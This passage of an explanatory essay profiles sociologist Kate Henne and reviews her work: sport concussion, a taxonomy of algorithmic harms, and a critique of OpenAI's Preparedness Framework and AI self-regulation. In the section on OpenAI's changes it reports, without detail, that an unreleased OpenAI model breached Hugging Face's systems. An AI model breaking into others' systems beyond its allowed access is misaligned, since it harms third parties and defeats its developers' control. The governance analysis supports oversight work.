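Clevenger's favourable *Book Review* (2026), in the *Global Sport Business Journal*, credits the book with extensive fieldwork and an important contribution on who gets represented in the debate. He also writes that public discussion favours the experiences of white male athletes, which is slightly oversimplified. Belcher was Black, and Junior Seau, the most famous football player diagnosed with CTE, was of Samoan descent. In these cases, fame and sex seem to have affected whose injury made the news more than race did.

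The cover carries praise from the historian Kathleen Bachynski and the sociologist Victoria Pitts-Taylor. Both have links to the book, as the authors thank Bachynski for discussing their ideas and draw on Pitts-Taylor's work.

The authors' distrust of small rule changes is also open to doubt. They think such changes help violent sports to carry on much as before. Yet they report that in 2013 Hockey Canada raised the minimum age for bodychecking, in which players ram each other off the puck, from eleven to thirteen. Diagnosed concussions among players under twelve then fell by up to 64 per cent. The change left professional hockey as violent as ever, but it spared many children an injury. The authors acknowledge this benefit and cite research in favour of raising the age again.

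RegNet's 2026 annual report on Issuu lists an article headed "Kate Henne's book wins prestigious sociology prize". The heading doesn't include the title of the book or the name of the prize. The book is very probably *Violent Impacts*, her most recent. The prize may be the Stephen Crook Memorial Prize, which the Australian Sociological Association (TASA) awards every two years for the best authored book in Australian sociology. According to TASA's *Stephen Crook Memorial Prize*, the 2026 round was for books dated 2024 or 2025, and the association usually announces the winner in late November. At least half of a book's authors must be members who live in Australia or lived there during some of the work. As one of two authors, Henne could meet this condition for the book. The dates fit, but TASA has not confirmed that this is the prize the book won.

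## The Justice and Technoscience Lab and its research on AI

Henne and her colleagues set up JusTech in 2019, while she was still working on brain injury. She told Hosking that they wanted to support students worried about the unintended harms of new technologies. She was probably employed by the University of Waterloo then, where, according to ANU, she held her research chair before becoming director of RegNet. The lab now belongs to RegNet.

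According to ANU's *Justice and Technoscience Lab*, the group studies how "power asymmetries" affect technoscience in practice and tries to guide regulators' responses. For example, a welfare office may use software to decide who gets a payment, while an applicant can't find out how the software works. Henne calls the lab agnostic about the technology itself. Its subjects include AI, climate finance, neurotechnologies (devices that read or alter brain activity) and digital public infrastructure, such as national identity and payment systems. This very wide range makes sense for a lab that began with students' worries.

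The lab's researchers study how people experience a technology's effects. They also summarise the large literature on bias and discrimination for engineers and policymakers, who may have no training in social science. Henne describes this as translation, and wants it to help people improve their systems' design. The lab also tries to involve civil society groups. Students are still a large part of her work. ANU lists four research students whom she mainly supervises and eight more whom she helps to supervise, though some may not belong to JusTech.

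Jenna Imad Harb often co-authors Henne's work on technology. After their article on police body-worn cameras, they turned to social protection, meaning pensions, unemployment benefits and similar support. Their forthcoming book, *Digital Welfare States*, is about how technology is changing this support. In a notorious example from 2016 to 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme spread welfare recipients' yearly income evenly across fortnights and demanded money back when the average did not match what they had reported. A casual worker who earned a lot in some months and nothing in others could get a bill for benefits she had been entitled to. A search for technical faults would have missed the problem because the software did what its designers intended.

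### A taxonomy of algorithmic harms

Researchers call this kind of damage sociotechnical harm because it arises from both a technology and the social conditions in which people use it. In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) created a single scheme for classifying the harms that computing researchers had described. Renee Shelby, the lead author, worked at Google Research and was a member of JusTech. Seven of the other ten authors worked at Google, two were at McGill University, and Henne was at ANU.

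The paper was meant to help engineers anticipate harms before a product reaches the public. Existing lists of harms mostly covered one type of system, such as image captioning, or one type of danger, such as cyberbullying, and researchers used different words for the same harm. An engineer whose product combined several models had no obvious place to start.

Shelby and colleagues did a scoping review, which maps the existing literature on a subject. In February 2022 they searched a computing database for phrases such as "algorithmic harm" and "data harm", and found 85 papers after removing duplicates. They found another 125 sources by following citations and searching the publications of advocacy groups and professional bodies. After they dropped 38 sources that were irrelevant or unavailable in full, 172 remained.

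Two researchers then read the sources independently and recorded each harm. A new kind of harm got a new code, and the team merged codes that meant the same thing, such as "physical harm" and "physical injury". They grouped related codes into clusters and usually named a cluster after the term that researchers cited most often. They repeated the sorting three times, until they had five classes:

| Class | What goes wrong | An example from the review |
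|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system reinforces demeaning or false beliefs about a group | Searches for names common among Black Americans brought up more adverts containing the word "arrest" |
| Allocative | A system distributes money or opportunities unfairly | Advertisers used race to decide who saw housing adverts |
| Quality-of-service | A system works worse for some groups | Speech recognition had a word error rate of 35 per cent for Black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers |
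| Interpersonal | A system damages relations between people, or a person's sense of control | A woman's car air conditioning kept turning off, and she learned that a second person was using the car's app |
| Societal | Effects build up across institutions, culture or the environment | Data centres use large amounts of water and energy |

The case of one woman's car best illustrates the word "sociotechnical". She had recently left a controlling partner, who then began to appear wherever she went. An app let two people control the car. Most couples would find such an app convenient, and a test of the app alone would find nothing wrong with it.

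The first three classes came from earlier research, where people already largely agreed on the terms. The team formed the interpersonal and societal classes during the sorting, and these two contain 134 of the initial codes, compared with 35 for the other three together. As a result, the societal class includes both stock market "flash crashes" and electronic waste, so an engineer who hears that her product risks societal harm learns very little until she looks at the sub-types.

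The paper also concludes that researchers agree most about representational and allocative harms and have studied them in the most depth. This finding is less informative than it appears because the team included both terms in its search. It chose them because they already dominated the field. Choosing terms this way is sensible for finding relevant papers but not for measuring which harms get the most attention.

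The authors also acknowledge that most of their sources were academic, in English and Western in outlook, and that they left out much of the work of community campaigners. They finished recording harms in July 2022, four months before the release of ChatGPT. They warn that a list can stop people from imagining harms that are not on it, and that nobody should use theirs to calculate how harmful a system is overall. They decline to tell companies how to control the harms. This makes the taxonomy easier for many organisations to adopt, but a company can use it to describe a harm precisely and still release the product.

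Henne was the third of the eleven authors. Hosking credits her and her team with co-developing the taxonomy, but this credit doesn't show how much of the analysis was hers.

### Applying the taxonomy to disability

Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri (2025) tested the 2023 categories in *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability*. They started with 423 publications, kept the 76 that discussed harms to disabled people in detail, and categorized 175 instances of harm. They found examples of every sub-type except environmental harm, and quality-of-service problems were especially common. This is good evidence that the categories apply beyond the literature they were drawn from.

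They also found three patterns the original had missed. A blind person may have no way to check an automatic description of a photograph. An organisation may rush to adopt a cheap assistive tool and weaken the support disabled people already had. Systems can also entrench the "medical model", which treats disability as a defect in the person and overlooks the surroundings that exclude them. Omitting the first pattern is serious, because AI users are usually advised to check a system's output.

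The boundaries between categories are less reliable. Both papers quote the same person's complaint about apps that recognise only two genders. Shelby and colleagues classify it as denying people the chance to identify themselves, whereas Wang and colleagues classify it as erasing social groups. Both classifications are defensible, and the 2023 authors had said that one case could involve several harms. But if an organisation wanted to count harms of each type, its totals would depend on who classified them.

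### Public servants and targeted advertising

Henne has also studied people who use AI at work. She and five co-authors wrote *The Future of Generative AI in Policy Work* (2025), a commissioned report published by the University of New South Wales. Generative AI produces text or images on request, and a policy official might use it to summarise submissions or draft a briefing. In an accompanying article for The Conversation, she and three of the co-authors reported that senior public servants expected generative AI to raise productivity but worried about the risks.

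In February 2026 Henne, Harb and four colleagues published an article in *Social Science Computer Review* on who is accountable for targeted advertising. According to its title, the article aims to "unblackbox" the role of "sociotemporalities", roughly the ways social life organises time. Timing is an obstacle to accountability because an advertising system picks an advert in a fraction of a second, and by the time a regulator asks why a job advert reached mostly men, the company may have replaced the model that made the choice.

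### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

A third project examines what OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, promises about its own products. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company looks for capabilities that could cause severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The April 2025 version tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that can improve itself.

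In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined what the framework obliges anyone to do. They used affordance theory, which examines what an object makes easy, hard or impossible for a particular person. In the theory's terms, a speed-limit sign "requests" that a driver slow down, while a car that won't start until she fastens her seat belt "demands" that she fasten it. An object can also encourage, discourage, refuse or merely allow an action.

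Coggins and colleagues compared OpenAI's framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the literature into 24 categories. They found requests for evaluation in only three categories, and only for some of the risks in each. Evaluation of discrimination, unequal performance and environmental damage is optional under the framework, so most of the harms in the 2023 taxonomy fall outside its main focus. However, they note that OpenAI tested two models of that period, o3 and o4-mini, for bias and fairness by other means.

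Coggins and colleagues' main finding is that the framework does not require OpenAI to evaluate any risk. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appoints the internal safety advisory group, can act without it, and can reject its recommendations. A board committee can reverse his decisions, but they doubt its independence because, they say, he co-leads it. They rely on the 2024 announcement of the committee's creation. Altman left the committee in September of that year, so this part of their criticism was already out of date.

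Their method also makes the main finding somewhat too easy to reach. They point out that the framework is only a PDF file, which can't force anyone to do anything, but the same is true of a statute's text. A statute binds a company because a court or regulator can enforce it, and the real weakness of OpenAI's document is that it has no enforcer. The chief executive's power to overrule his safety advisers is a stronger argument for their finding than the file format.

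OpenAI had earlier released its o1 model after rating it a "medium" risk for biological and chemical threats. The 2025 version of its safety framework drops the low and medium ratings because they had played no part in operations. Coggins and colleagues say this encourages the release of medium-risk models, although "allows" would be fairer on their own scale. They also criticise a clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous system. OpenAI may do so only if it announces the change, stays more protective than the competitor and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. These are real conditions, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

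Henne was not an author of this 2025 preprint, and its findings predate her involvement, so they should not be attributed to her. She joined for the version in the proceedings of the 2026 Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency, where she is fourth of seven authors, according to the University of Notre Dame Australia's profile of co-author Dr Lorenn Ruster. That version has a milder title, *Affordance Analyses of AI Safety Policies*, which puts the method first and omits the claim that the framework guarantees nothing.

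### What OpenAI has changed since

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, after one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, Astra, seemed close to the framework's highest risk level for cyberattacks. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached this level, and it still linked to the April 2025 framework as the one in force. OpenAI does not appear to have published the replacement yet.

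OpenAI also paused training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of one kind on hold. This counts against the preprint's pessimism, because a nonbinding framework seems to have influenced an expensive decision. However, the company made that decision itself, after one of its models had broken into someone else's systems.

Changes in the law have had a clearer effect. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a far lower threshold than the one OpenAI set in its voluntary rules. It also covers "harmful manipulation", such as interference in elections. Goldman and Kahn (2025) had reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk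 under its voluntary rules. Regulators thus got the subject back into OpenAI's written policy within about a year and a half.

### Henne's views on regulating AI

In her interview with Hosking, Henne said that regulators are good at identifying acute risks but less equipped for systemic ones, which may seem minor but do broad damage at scale. A chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent is an acute risk. A hiring tool that ranks women slightly lower is a systemic risk if thousands of employers use it, and the harm may seem minor because each rejected applicant sees only one rejection. OpenAI's criteria for choosing which risks to track illustrate her point. Among other criteria, a risk must be measurable, and its harm must be either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. This excludes harm that builds up slowly and can be remedied, however many people it affects.

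A reasonable defence of this narrow focus is that testers have limited time and nobody can undo a mass poisoning, so it makes sense to look for that first. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the revision would sharpen its focus on the risks that matter most. Henne's point is a better argument for additional work on systemic harms than against testing for acute ones.

She also thinks self-regulation works only in industries with settled norms and agreement on the need to prevent harm. Even there, a government or other outside body often has to impose sanctions to maintain those norms, and she says AI does not yet have such an arrangement. She suggests learning from aviation and other safety-critical industries how to reward good practice and when to pause.

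The alternative is to let companies write most of the rules, at least for now. They know their models best and can revise a policy in weeks as they understand the risks better, while a legislature may take years to amend a law that sets the wrong threshold. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve developers that had published them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* assessed the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic and judged such documents beneficial on balance. Twelve similar policies in about two years suggest that norms are forming faster than Henne's description implies.

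Outside checking has grown too. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organisations would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. This goes some way towards the third party that Henne wants. But the assessors are there by agreement with OpenAI, and they can criticise its decisions but not punish them. Given the laws in California and the EU, her claim that AI has no outside enforcer is now too broad, but she is right that voluntary schemes don't supply one.

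Henne also worries about ritualism, where an organisation adopts a policy that looks right on paper but doesn't follow it in practice. This has long been a theme at RegNet, whose founders studied it in nursing home regulation. An AI company would be engaging in ritualism if it tested every model for bias but released them all regardless of the results. Law alone doesn't solve this problem. OpenAI's legal framework defines levels of danger for cyberattacks but not for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That may well be true of influence campaigns, which depend on how people use a model, but it also means that outsiders can't yet tell from the document whether OpenAI is doing enough.

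Henne thinks Australia could pilot different regulatory models. She told Hosking that the country has a reputation for regulatory innovation and close relationships in Asia and the Pacific, where governments are starting to build their own AI systems. But the leading developers are in the United States and China, and Australia has too small a share of their customers to have much power over how they train their models. It has much more say over how its own agencies use them. Coggins and colleagues note that Australian public servants increasingly use Microsoft 365 Copilot, which runs on OpenAI's models. The government could make independent testing a condition of contracts for such tools without waiting for another country to act.
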